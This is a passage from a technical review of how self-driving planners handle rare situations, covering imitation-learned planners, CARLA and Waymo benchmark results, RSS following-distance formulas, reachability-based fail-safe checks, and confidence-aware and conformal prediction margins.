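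The team found out what the planner had learned by changing the scene by hand. When they moved some roadworks into the opposite lane, the planner still steered as though the roadworks were in its own lane. When they removed the cones but left the warning sign, it drove at the sign. It could plan a path around roadworks from a moderate distance, but from close up it planned a path into them, because the teacher had always changed lanes in much the same way.

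In another test, the car was waiting to pass an obstacle while traffic approached. Once the team had turned the car 10 to 15 degrees, the planner abruptly raised its target speed despite the traffic. In the training data, the teacher turned to pass only when the road was clear, so a turned car always coincided with a clear road. More recordings of the same teacher would only strengthen the planner's reliance on this pattern. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied obstacles, timings and demonstrations.

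A wider comparison shows that rules do not solve the problem either. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues, 2025) compares eight planners in CARLA under the same scoring system. The table gives average driving scores out of 100 for two groups of scenarios: conflicts with other vehicles at junctions, and obstacles such as roadworks, crashed cars and opening doors.

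| Planner | Kind | Input | Junction conflicts | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | rule-based | simulator's true data | 68.9 | 35.9 |
| CaRL | learned by trial and error | simulator's true data | 47.9 | 35.5 |
| TF++ | learned by imitation | camera and lidar | 79.3 | 33.7 |
| PlanT 2.0 | learned by imitation | simulator's true data | 75.1 | 32.8 |
| Diffusion-Planner | learned by imitation | simulator's true data | 43.4 | 23.8 |
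| MTR+MPC | learned prediction, optimised plan | simulator's true data | 44.1 | 19.3 |
| InterFuser | learned by imitation | cameras and lidar | 47.6 | 9.8 |
| TCP | learned by imitation | camera | 24.4 | 6.3 |

Two learned planners beat the rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, at junctions, but none beat it on obstacles, where the best four planners scored almost the same. Scores also differed widely between individual scenarios, which the averages don't show. PlanT 2.0 scored 98 at passing a parked obstacle but 7 at one type of roadworks. Diffusion-Planner scored 92 for a hazard at the side of the lane, while PDM-Lite scored 8. Diffusion-Planner was trained on nuPlan data and ran in CARLA without retraining, so distribution shift may explain some of its low scores elsewhere.

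### How an ordinary turn becomes unfamiliar

A learned planner can also create its own rare situations. A small steering error can make the car enter a junction pointing several degrees the wrong way. Human drivers seldom do this, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover.

*LaWanle* tests learned planners on 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators built from real driving logs. Six leading models passed 36% of the turns on average, and the highest pass rate any of them reached on one simulator was 68%. The recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%. Four of the models had succeeded on 86% to 95% of turns in NAVSIM, a test that scores short plans from positions close to a human driver's path. In most failures, the car left the road, stalled or did not take the turn, with no other traffic involved.

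On many turns, the same model passed from one starting position and failed from another, even though the car's two approaches to the junction looked alike until it entered. The team therefore selected turns that three models had passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance. When the rotation was toward a model's weaker side, the models failed between a fifth and a third of those turns. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

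The reverse experiment gives stronger evidence that heading errors caused the failures. The team took 71 failed turns and corrected each plan by the car's heading error, usually less than 2 degrees. This fixed 36 of them, while rotating the plans by the same amount in a random direction fixed three.

The remedy was to train the model on situations that its own driving had produced. The team retrained 5% of the weights in an open-source lane-keeping model. Training on recorded driving raised its pass rate in one simulator from 19% to 51%. The team then let the model drive in that simulator and trained it on the correct response to the positions it ended up in, which raised the rate to 76%. Its pass rate also rose in the two simulators where it had not trained, from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%.

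A more targeted fix helped less. The team pushed the car off its line during turns and trained the model to steer back. The retrained model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model trained for as long without the new examples, but it passed no more turns when driving by itself. Scenario boosting may have the same problem, since training on a failure that is easy to name and reproduce may not fix the version that occurs naturally.

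### Human ratings of rare cases

These simulators contain few truly odd events. Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset has 4,021 real 20-second clips of rare situations, with views from eight cameras. In its open-loop test, a planner sees the scene up to a critical moment and proposes a path for the next five seconds.

Xu and colleagues had trained raters choose three possible paths for each critical moment and score each path out of 10, so that the recorded drive would not be treated as the only right answer. Raters deducted two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They could deduct more if a path had several faults. At least one path in every scene had to be acceptable.

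A planner's path receives the score of a rated path if it stays close enough to it after three and five seconds. At 11 metres per second or more, "close enough" at five seconds means within 7.2 metres along the road and 1.8 metres to the side. Beyond that, the score falls quickly:

- score = rater's score × 0.1^(excess), where excess = (distance ÷ allowed distance) − 1

A path 2.16 metres to the side of one rated 10 has an excess of 0.2 and scores 6.3 at that moment. The final score averages the results at three and five seconds and cannot fall below 4. The allowance is generous for a safety test, because at these speeds a path within 1 metre of the best one after three seconds can be 1.7 metres to the side of it after five and still get full marks, even if a pedestrian is there.

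*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the highest score in a published paper, 8.135. It uses Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that takes in images and text, writes out its reasoning, and then produces a path. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores slightly lower with a much simpler planner that has no language model. This planner proposes 64 paths and judges each one using the parts of the camera images that the path passes through. The table adds earlier results on the same hidden test, including those from *DriveMA* (2026) and *Poutine* (2025), with scores on the hardest hand-picked cases where available.

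| Planner | Language model | Overall score | Hardest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, adjusted by Seo and Joa | yes | 8.135 | – |
| GGDriver | no | 8.110 | – |
| DriveMA, larger version | yes | 8.079 | – |
| DriveMA, smaller version | yes | 8.060 | 7.251 |
| RAP | no | 8.043 | 7.204 |
| Poutine | yes | 7.986 | – |
| Swin-Trajectory | no | 7.543 | 6.670 |

The top scores on this test have little room to improve. *Poutine* reports that the recorded human drives scored only 8.13 in a separate comparison, where an early version of its own model scored 8.12. That version scored 7.91 on the hidden test, so the human score is not directly comparable with the scores in the table. Some planners also trained on the score itself. Poutine used it as a reward, and GGDriver used it to learn to rank paths.

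A planner can score nearly as well as a human and still be less safe. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, took 151 scenes from the dataset and asked people whether a planner's departure from the human path added a danger. An AI system then sorted the dangers into 32 types, and people reviewed the results. A re-creation of Poutine added at least one danger in 65% of scenes, and RAP in 51%. Of the paths with the highest rater scores, 40% still added at least one danger.

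The annotators looked for any plausible extra risk, so those percentages are not crash rates. They used the human path as the reference, so it could not count as dangerous. For collision risks alone, the figures were 17% for Poutine and 9% for RAP. The project's own researchers agreed on 79% of labels, and outside annotators were less consistent. Still, RAP, the planner without a language model, came out safer in this comparison, a difference that the rater score does not show.

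### Have reasoning models narrowed the gap?

Liu and Feng hoped that models that can reason could make up for missing examples, as people do when they learn to drive in less than 100 hours. In published results, reasoning models have narrowed the gap on rare cases only slightly, if at all. The best reasoning model leads GGDriver by 0.025 points on WOD-E2E. On the hardest cases, the smaller DriveMA leads RAP by 0.047.

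Seo and Joa tested the effect of reasoning more directly. Alpamayo 1.5 builds its path in a series of small steps, each influenced by the reasoning text it has just written. They calculated every step with and without that text, then blended the two results to make the influence weaker or stronger. The model passed 243 of 300 closed-loop simulations with the text removed and 252 with it at normal strength. Each scene ran only once, so chance could account for some of the difference. The model had also learned to drive with the text present, so removing it puts the model at a disadvantage.

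The best result, 262, came from a small additional network that set how strongly the text influenced each step. On 358 held-out Waymo scenes, doubling the text's influence lowered the rater score from 8.24 to 7.97. In one simulated scene, the text called for a lane change that the road did not allow, and the unmodified model followed the text and left the recorded path. Engineers can inspect a written explanation, but errors in it can also cause driving errors.

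Planners that reason also fail many turns. In *LaWanle*, Alpamayo 1.5 passed 66% of turns in the simulator its developers use, but only 28% and 42% in the other two.

### General-purpose models at the wheel

Driving models such as Alpamayo have been trained on a great deal of traffic, so a purer test of reasoning is to use a model that has probably had no special training in driving. Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026), in *DrivingBench*, gave four general-purpose models control of a real Toyota Corolla on a 127-metre course marked with cones in a car park. The models received images from the car's cameras and chose its steering and speed, up to 3.5 metres per second. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake. Each model had up to three attempts and could review its mistakes between attempts.

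| Model | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | finished, on second attempt |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% |

Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first corner, usually because the model misjudged which side of a line of cones to drive on. GPT-5.6 Sol first assumed that the colour of the cones marked the side. It later recognised this mistake, but then drove to almost the same place and failed again. Grok 4.6 planned to send each new command before the last one ran out, but on its next attempt every command came too late.

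After running wide on its first attempt, GPT-6 Astra planned to use shorter, slower movements. It followed that plan on its second attempt, driving at 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second and checking the cameras 33 times instead of 13. With one trial per model, the ranking is uncertain, and the car's limited steering made some errors impossible to correct. But one success is enough to show that a general-purpose model can learn an unfamiliar driving task from a single failure, without thousands of examples.

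It moved at well below walking pace and took 4 minutes 44 seconds to reach the finish zone, on a course that Ramabadran and colleagues expect a person to complete in well under a minute. GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.9 seconds to issue a new driving command after its previous action, and Claude Fable 5.1 took 22 seconds. At 14 metres per second, the robotaxi in the first section would cover 69 metres in 4.9 seconds, and the stopped van was 60 metres ahead of it.

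## What can be guaranteed if other road users stay within assumed limits?

The planners in the last two sections act on a forecast of what other road users will do, and they can fail when people do something else. Worst-case methods instead use limits, set by an engineer, on how hard other cars can brake, accelerate or swerve. The software prepares for every movement within those limits, and the car may proceed only while it has a safe way to stop whichever of them happens. The method therefore depends on the limits being correct.

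### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns the legal duty of care into formulas. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give you, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can without causing another.

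The first rule leads to a minimum following distance based on the worst case. In that case, the car in front brakes as hard as the limits allow, while the car behind accelerates for a moment before responding and then brakes only as hard as it always can.

- minimum gap = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| vᵣ, v_f | speeds of the rear and front cars | 20 m/s each |
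| ρ | response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | greatest acceleration of the rear car while it responds | 2 m/s² |
| b | braking the rear car can always manage | 4 m/s² |
| B | hardest braking by the front car | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

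- dry road: 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 m
- wet road, with b down to 3 m/s²: 10 + 0.25 + 73.5 − 25 ≈ 59 m

A wet road would usually weaken the front car's braking too. If B fell to 6, the gap would be 50 metres. But the front car may have better tyres, so a cautious engineer leaves B at 8.

Suppose the software does not detect that the road is wet, and the robotaxi follows at 40 metres. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the robotaxi has 18 metres too little room to stop and hits the stopped car at about 10.5 m/s (38 km/h). The crash happens because one of the numbers in the formula was wrong, although the formula itself is correct.

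### How the proof works

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous once the gap falls below the minimum. The rear car must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and after that it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

The proof is by induction. Before a car can hit the one in front, the gap between them must become dangerous. At that moment, the gap is still just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. Afterwards the gap is safe again or the car is standing still, and the same argument applies again. With several cars nearby, the software calculates a limit on its own car's acceleration for each of them and applies the strictest.

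*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of the rule for cars travelling one behind the other, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. It also converts the proven model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a gap in the original formula's scope. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, which is enough only if the front car can brake harder than the rear one. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², with the other values unchanged. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero because the rear car stops in a shorter distance. But the rear car gains 0.75 metres on the front car during its response time and another 1.1 metres before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of almost 2 metres. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases.

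### A blameless car can still crash

RSS treats sideways movement in a similar way. Two cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so only the sideways distance keeps them apart. If one drifts towards the other, its proper response is to stop drifting. If it keeps drifting and they collide, the drifting car is responsible.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car responds properly, none will collide. For a robotaxi among human drivers, they guarantee only that it will not cause a crash. Their example is a car in the middle lane of a busy highway, surrounded by other cars. It cannot ensure that it won't be hit, and it could avoid such positions only by staying parked.

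The fifth rule of RSS gives some protection against drivers who break the other rules. If another car fails to respond properly, the robotaxi has to look for an evasive manoeuvre. To plan one, it assumes that the other driver will keep braking or accelerating at the present rate. RSS therefore relies on a single forecast after that driver has already behaved unexpectedly.

Responsibility is also an imperfect measure of good driving. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can assign responsibility poorly when a car helps other road users by departing from its proper response.

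### Reachable sets

RSS needs separate definitions for following, cutting in and crossing. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, used a more general method and tried it in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. For each moment in the near future, the software calculates a road user's reachable set:

- reachable set at time t = every state (position, speed and direction) that some permitted movement could produce by t, from any starting state consistent with the measurements
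- occupancy at time t = all the ground the road user could cover in those states
- the robotaxi's path is safe if its own occupancy never overlaps anyone else's

The robotaxi from the first section was travelling at 14 m/s, with a van stopped 60 metres ahead and another car 25 metres behind in the left lane, travelling at 16 m/s. Assume that the other car can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², the limit that Pek, Koschi and Althoff use in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*. Measured from the robotaxi's present position, the possibilities are:

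| Time | Other car, if it brakes | Other car, if it accelerates | Robotaxi at steady speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | −13 m | −5 m | 14 m |
| 2 s | −9 m | 23 m | 28 m |
| 3 s | −9 m | 59 m | 42 m |

The range grows from 8 to 68 metres in two seconds. The other car could draw level after 2.3 seconds, so the software cannot assume the left lane is free after that. Only very fast cars accelerate this hard, but the set has to include them.

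Assuming that other road users follow traffic rules makes the sets smaller. If the software assumes that the other car will stop accelerating at 20 m/s, that car cannot draw level for 4.3 seconds. Pek and colleagues assume a maximum speed of this kind, and also that nobody reverses in a lane or moves into a lane for oncoming traffic. When a road user breaks one of these assumptions, the software drops it for that road user alone. This handles a driver who is already speeding, but before a violation begins, the sets can be too small to include it.

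### Checking a fail-safe path in every cycle

Engineers cannot do these checks in advance. Pek and colleagues estimate that ten road users on five lanes can produce about 10⁸² distinct situations, even with only 20 possible values for each variable. Their software therefore checks each plan just before the car carries it out:

1. It calculates the occupancies of everyone nearby over the next few seconds.
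2. It takes the first part of the planner's intended path and attaches a fail-safe path, such as braking to a stop or swerving onto the shoulder.
3. It checks the combined path against the occupancies, allowing for errors in the car's own steering and braking.
4. If the path passes, the car drives the first part of it. If no new path passes, the car follows the fail-safe path from an earlier cycle, which has already passed.

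In the example, braking at 4 m/s² would stop the robotaxi in 24.5 metres. It can hold its speed for about 2.5 seconds while it watches the other driver and still stop behind the van. Every new measurement shrinks the sets again, so a merge that looks impossible now may be provably safe a second later.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) states the two assumptions behind this argument, that the car starts with a safe path and that the calculated sets are exact or too large. Its planner also calculates sets for road users who might be hidden from view.

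The check does not depend on how the planner chose its path, so engineers can apply it to a learned planner that nobody fully understands. *SanDRA* (2025) applies it to a large language model that makes driving decisions. The guarantee still holds only if other road users follow the assumed traffic rules.

### What the tests found

Pek and colleagues demonstrated their method in two scenarios. On a highway, where a car might suddenly move into the robotaxi's lane, the software had prepared a path onto the shoulder. In a city scene recorded by BMW, a pedestrian crossed against a red light about 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 13.8 m/s, and the fail-safe path avoided a collision. The calculations took 16 and 14 milliseconds on a modest computer, so computing time does not prevent the method's use.

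The pedestrian scenario assumes that people on foot accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². At that rate, someone standing still reaches only 1.2 m/s after two seconds, a walking pace. A child who breaks into a run would leave the predicted set almost at once.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger test on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The goal was "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The car drove only safe paths, even when the check was paired with a planner that was unaware of other road users. In a press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2020), Althoff says that the simulations showed no loss of driving performance.

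Because the planner was deliberately blind, this is good evidence that the safety check works as designed. It is weaker evidence about long-tail cases, because the guarantee does not cover illegal behaviour that has not yet begun. A recording also cannot show how the drivers behind would have reacted to a sudden stop.

These methods generally treat a stopped car as safe, but during the San Francisco power cut, stopped robotaxis blocked junctions and a fire engine. The check also misses mistakes that don't put the car on a collision course with another road user, such as driving into a flood.

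### Limits wide enough for rare behaviour can stop the car

Applying the RSS formula to the same merge shows how much depends on the limits. The robotaxi would become the front car, and the human driver 25 metres back would need enough room to respond. Assume that this driver takes one second to react and might accelerate at 2 m/s² in the meantime:

- driver brakes at 4 m/s²: 16 + 1 + 40.5 − 12.25 ≈ 45 m
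- driver brakes at 8 m/s²: 16 + 1 + 20.25 − 12.25 = 25 m

The robotaxi has to stay behind the van with the cautious value, while with the other value it can only just merge and relies on the driver to make an emergency stop if necessary. Neither calculation accounts for a driver who looks at a phone for two seconds.

Assuming limits that are too extreme brings back the freezing robot problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if the car in front could brake infinitely hard, the cars behind would have to treat it as stationary. The gap in the earlier example would grow from 40 metres to 65. Similarly, Koopman and colleagues note that a child could run out from behind any parked car, but a car that always drove as if this were about to happen would cause permanent gridlock.

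Fail-safe planning is a partial answer, since the car has to guarantee only that its next few seconds are safe and that it can then stop safely, leaving the rest of the manoeuvre open. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) still consider worst-case monitors too quick to intervene, and they narrow the assumed limits on a driver's behaviour while the driver seems predictable. This makes the car more useful, but safety then depends on detecting in time when the driver stops being predictable.

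### Perception errors

A proof about movement starts from sensor data. Reachable sets can account for a bounded error in position or speed, because the software can compute them from a range of starting states. But it computes no reachable set for a pedestrian it has not detected. Misclassification also matters, because the software chooses its limits by type of road user. In Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly reclassified the woman, and a set-based system with the same perception would have kept changing the limits it assumed for her.

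Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundancy, with at least two independent sensing systems able to detect any object. Their target is at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers, and they say about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to validate the sensing. In a simplified calculation, if two independent systems each make a dangerous error in one hour out of 31,600, both do so in the same hour only once in a billion hours.

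That figure no longer holds if the errors share a cause. Suppose 1% of one system's errors come from something that also blinds the other, such as heavy spray. The two systems then fail together about once in 3 million hours, roughly 300 times more often than the target. A rare condition that nobody has recorded could easily be one of these shared causes.

Newer work measures perception error and includes it in the guarantee. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) estimates statistical bounds on a neural network's errors and uses them to calculate reachable sets. The bounds vary with the system's state because perception is often worse in some states than in others. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) likewise treats perception errors as random quantities that engineers have to measure,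 and reserves strict guarantees for simple components such as the safety checks.

A statistically calibrated set contains the next outcome with a stated probability, not with certainty. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) warns that such a set can achieve that probability and still be far from the full reachable set. A set that covers 99% of outcomes could leave out every long-tail case.

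### Choosing the limits

The robotaxi cannot determine the correct value of B because it has no information about the brakes and tyres of the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and argue that regulators should set the values, since these values determine what each driver may assume about the others. A regulator can settle who is to blame when a car brakes harder than the agreed limit, but the car behind may still hit it.

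Koopman and colleagues calculated how much the choice changes the minimum gap between two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds. The table gives some of these gaps in metres, with braking as a fraction of g (9.8 m/s²). The lowest range for the rear car corresponds to ice.

| Front car's braking | Rear car: 0.05–0.1 g | Rear car: 0.3–0.4 g | Rear car: 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
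| 0.3–0.5 g | 664 | 68 | 9 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 | 100 | 41 |
| over 1 g | 727 | 132 | 72 |

If a car assumed one worst case for all conditions, it would have to leave a gap of more than 700 metres on a dry summer road. But any smaller gap relies on knowing the state of the road under each car's tyres, and two cars can brake differently on the same stretch if one has its wheels on a cleared track and the other on ice.

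The proof does not cover long-tail events that break its assumptions outright. For example, a boulder may fall onto the road, and the car in front may hit it and stop faster than any brakes could stop it. A lorry may spill its load of slime eels, making the road slippery. Or the car in front may swerve away to reveal a much slower one.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "flat, dry motorway" and "possible ice on a hill". Engineers prove safety within each, and the car switches between them according to evidence such as the temperature or a ball rolling into the street. The car can then keep short gaps on dry roads and long ones on ice. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car recognises which small domain it is in, and it fails to do so when a spill makes the road slippery on a sunny day. The mathematics of switching was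 left to future work. Intel, which was then testing cars that used RSS, paid for the research and employed one of its three authors.

A more modest option is to report how much the result changes with the assumptions. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) does this for a measure of rear-end risk, using reaction times of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds and a range of braking rates. In the first worked example, the minimum gaps for those reaction times are about 40, 57 and 73 metres respectively.

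### Setting the limits from data

Developers could instead measure how people drive and set the limits accordingly. *SafeCast* (2025) estimates acceleration and braking limits for RSS from the recorded movements of nearby road users instead of using fixed values. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adapts the safety margins to the surroundings using a model that interprets images and text. It cites calibration studies in which values that matched average human driving could be too lax in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones.

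A more basic problem is that recorded driving contains few emergencies. *Urban Deceleration Behavior Modes Under Scene Context* (2026) examined braking in Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic, and found no event that began with two seconds or less to a collision. Such data show how people slow down for a junction but not how hard they would brake if a child ran out, so a braking limit based on the data would probably be too low.

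*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) learns limits for each driver during the encounter. The software starts with an assumed range of accelerations. When a driver's acceleration falls outside it, the software enlarges the range to the smallest ellipse that contains both the old range and the new observation. It also allows for a bounded error in the measured position and speed. The planner then calculates two paths that start the same way. The first assumes that the other driver keeps a constant velocity, and the second avoids everywhere the driver could go by accelerating within the learned range.

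The theorems hold only while the driver stays inside that range. If a driver has kept within 2 m/s² and then brakes at 8 m/s², their car will be 12 metres behind the nearest predicted position after two seconds. Yang and colleagues note that engineers can avoid this by starting with the worst-case range. But their update rule only enlarges the range, so a self-driving car that starts with the worst case keeps it and remains as cautious as before.

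Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, fit limits to measurements more rigorously. They take an existing model of how a system moves and add uncertainty to its starting state, inputs and outputs. They then use optimisation to find the smallest amounts of uncertainty that account for every recorded movement. They also derive a bound on the probability that new behaviour falls outside the model, without assuming a particular distribution.

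The bound assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the recordings. Lützow and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems and an industrial robot, where engineers can repeat the same movements under similar conditions. Engineers have no such control over drivers on a public road, and the calculated probability would no longer be justified after a distribution shift, such as the first icy morning of winter.

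## Can a car tell how wrong its predictions are while it drives?

Error limits fitted to recorded traffic become unreliable when conditions change, so a car needs to measure its own errors as it drives. Its software can score each forecast within a second or two by comparing it with what the other driver did. Confidence-aware prediction uses these scores to give a driver model less weight as soon as someone behaves unexpectedly. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a safety margin.

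### Confidence as a number

In the Boltzmann model, the parameter β describes how reliably a person picks the best action. Fisac and colleagues instead treat β as a measure of how far to trust the model. When someone does something the model rated very unlikely, β should fall. At β = 0, the model gives no information about what the person will do next.

The software spreads its belief over several values of β and updates it after every action, using Bayes' rule:

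- new belief in a value of β ∝ old belief in it × probability of the observed action under that value

Suppose a driver has two options whose rewards differ by one unit. The software initially assigns a 90% probability to β being 5 and a 10% probability to it being 0. The driver then takes the worse option.

- β = 5: 0.9 × 1/(1 + e⁵) ≈ 0.006
- β = 0: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05
- new belief that β is 0: 0.05/(0.05 + 0.006) ≈ 89%

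The predicted chance that the driver picks the worse option next time rises from about 6% to 45%. Confidence returns more slowly, because an expected action is only about twice as likely under β = 5 as under β = 0. The probability of β = 0 falls back below 10% only after seven expected actions in a row.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. They compared the updated β with two fixed values, 0.05 and 10. When people avoided a coffee spill that was missing from the model, the drone with the updated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than both fixed versions, which came closer to people. When people headed for a destination missing from the model, all three versions kept similar distances, but the updated one was several seconds faster. The drone flew at no more than 0.25 metres per second in each direction,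 so it had far more time to react than a car in traffic.

The method also underestimates the risk of a collision. The planner rejects a path if the chance of a collision exceeds 1% at any one moment, but it does not add up the risk over the whole path. Ten moments with independent risks of 1% would give a total risk of nearly 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

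### A distracted driver at a roundabout

Tian and colleagues applied the same idea to a simulated car merging into a roundabout near a human driver. A safety monitor overrides the planner when the car is about to enter a state from which it might be unable to avoid a collision. The worst-case monitor guards against everything the other car can physically do, while the confidence-aware monitor ignores manoeuvres that are very unlikely under its driver model. As β falls, fewer manoeuvres count as unlikely, so the confidence-aware monitor behaves more like the worst-case one.

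The driver model is a game in which one driver leads and the other responds. The software estimates which role the human has taken at the same time as it estimates β. Tian and colleagues tested three kinds of simulated driver:

| Simulated driver | Monitor | Collisions | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | worst-case | 0% | 23.3 |
| Follows the model | confidence-aware | 0% | 4.7 |
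| Follows it with errors | worst-case | 0% | 29.8 |
| Follows it with errors | confidence-aware | 0% | 7.3 |
| Distracted | worst-case | 0% | 42.1 |
| Distracted | confidence-aware | 0% | 41.7 |
| Distracted | always trusts the model | 25% | 11.3 |

The confidence-aware monitor intervened much less often than the worst-case monitor when drivers were cooperative, and almost as often when they were distracted. Each row covers 20 runs, so the 25% represents five collisions. Zero collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The experiment is decent evidence that checking the model helps, but it can't show that crashes would be rare.

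The simulated distracted driver held steering and acceleration constant throughout, which gave the software time to detect that the driver was not responding. A driver who glances at a phone just as a robotaxi cuts in may appear normal until they need to brake. In the cut-in example from the section on driver models, braking could prevent the crash only within the first 1.7 seconds or so. Much of that time would pass before the software could distinguish a missing reaction from an ordinary delay.

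### Checking a neural network's forecasts

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) extended the method to Trajectron++, a learned predictor. This network outputs a bell curve for each future control action, such as acceleration. The software divides the curve's variance by β, which ranges from 1 down to 0.03. At the lowest setting, the curve is nearly six times as wide. The software then calculates everywhere the other car could go with actions in this wider range.

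Nakamura and Bansal chose two scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset that resembled little else in it. In the first, a driver made a U-turn from the rightmost lane as the simulated self-driving car approached at 21 metres per second. With the confidence check, the software detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped the car by braking at 4.2 m/s². Without the check, it detected the danger at 10 metres, and the car crashed despite braking at 10 m/s². In the second scene, a driver ran a stop sign. The software detected the danger at 48 metres with the check and at 6 metres without it, and again only the car with the check avoided a crash.

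They set the lowest value of β by hand so that it would work on these same two scenes. The results show that the method can help with a rare manoeuvre, but they don't show how often it would make a car brake unnecessarily.

Low confidence also widens the forecast only across movements the model allows, and only for road users the car has detected. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the car observes no surprising actions from them, so β stays high.

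### Turning past errors into a margin

Conformal prediction needs no theory of why people move as they do. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, used it to put a margin around the forecasts of a neural network. The calculation is short:

1. Collect K calibration cases that played no part in training the predictor.
2. In each case, measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions.
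3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a failure probability δ, and use the error in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the margin.

With 99 cases and a failure probability of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 metres, the next forecast has at least a 95% chance of being wrong by no more than 1.8 metres, so the planner stays 1.8 metres further from the predicted position than it otherwise would.

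This works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the errors, old and new, so it has a 95% chance of landing in the first 95. The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. Cases drawn independently from the same traffic satisfy this. The guarantee holds even for a poor predictor, but its large errors lead to a large margin.

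Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA simulator, where a car had to cross a junction with four pedestrians. They used 1,500 calibration cases and allowed a 5% chance of failure. The car came closer to a pedestrian than the limit allowed in one of 100 test runs. But they made practical changes that the proof does not cover. They used the smallest of several calculated margins for each forecast length, and let the planner violate the margin slightly when it could find no other solution. They also calibrated for 30 time steps, although each run had 60.

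### Why one in a million needs a million cases

The position in step 4 cannot be higher than the number of cases, which sets a minimum for K:

- (K + 1)(1 − δ) ≤ K, so K ≥ 1/δ − 1
- 5% failure probability: at least 19 cases
- 1%: at least 99 cases
- one in a million: at least 999,999 cases

The formula gives an infinite margin if the set has fewer cases than the minimum. With exactly the minimum, the margin equals the largest error in the set, so one faulty recording can determine it.

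A guarantee that covers several moments needs more cases. Lindemann and colleagues divide the failure probability equally among the time steps. For a one-in-a-million guarantee over 30 steps, this method needs at least 29,999,999 cases. The cases must also be separate encounters, because successive moments in one encounter are closely related.

Even with a million exchangeable cases, the guarantee is an average over all encounters, so the margin can still fail in the rare ones. Suppose 99% of encounters are ordinary and 1% are strange. A margin that holds in 96% of the ordinary encounters and none of the strange ones still holds in 95% overall. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each input is generally unattainable without assumptions about the distribution.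 Engineers can calibrate separately for categories such as night or rain, but each category then needs its own data.

The basic guarantee also averages over the calibration sets engineers might have collected. With 99 cases and a target miss rate of 5%, about one set in ten produces a margin that holds less than about 92% of the time. Larger sets reduce this variation, and stricter versions of the method use a wider margin to allow for it.

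### Calibrating the planner's choice

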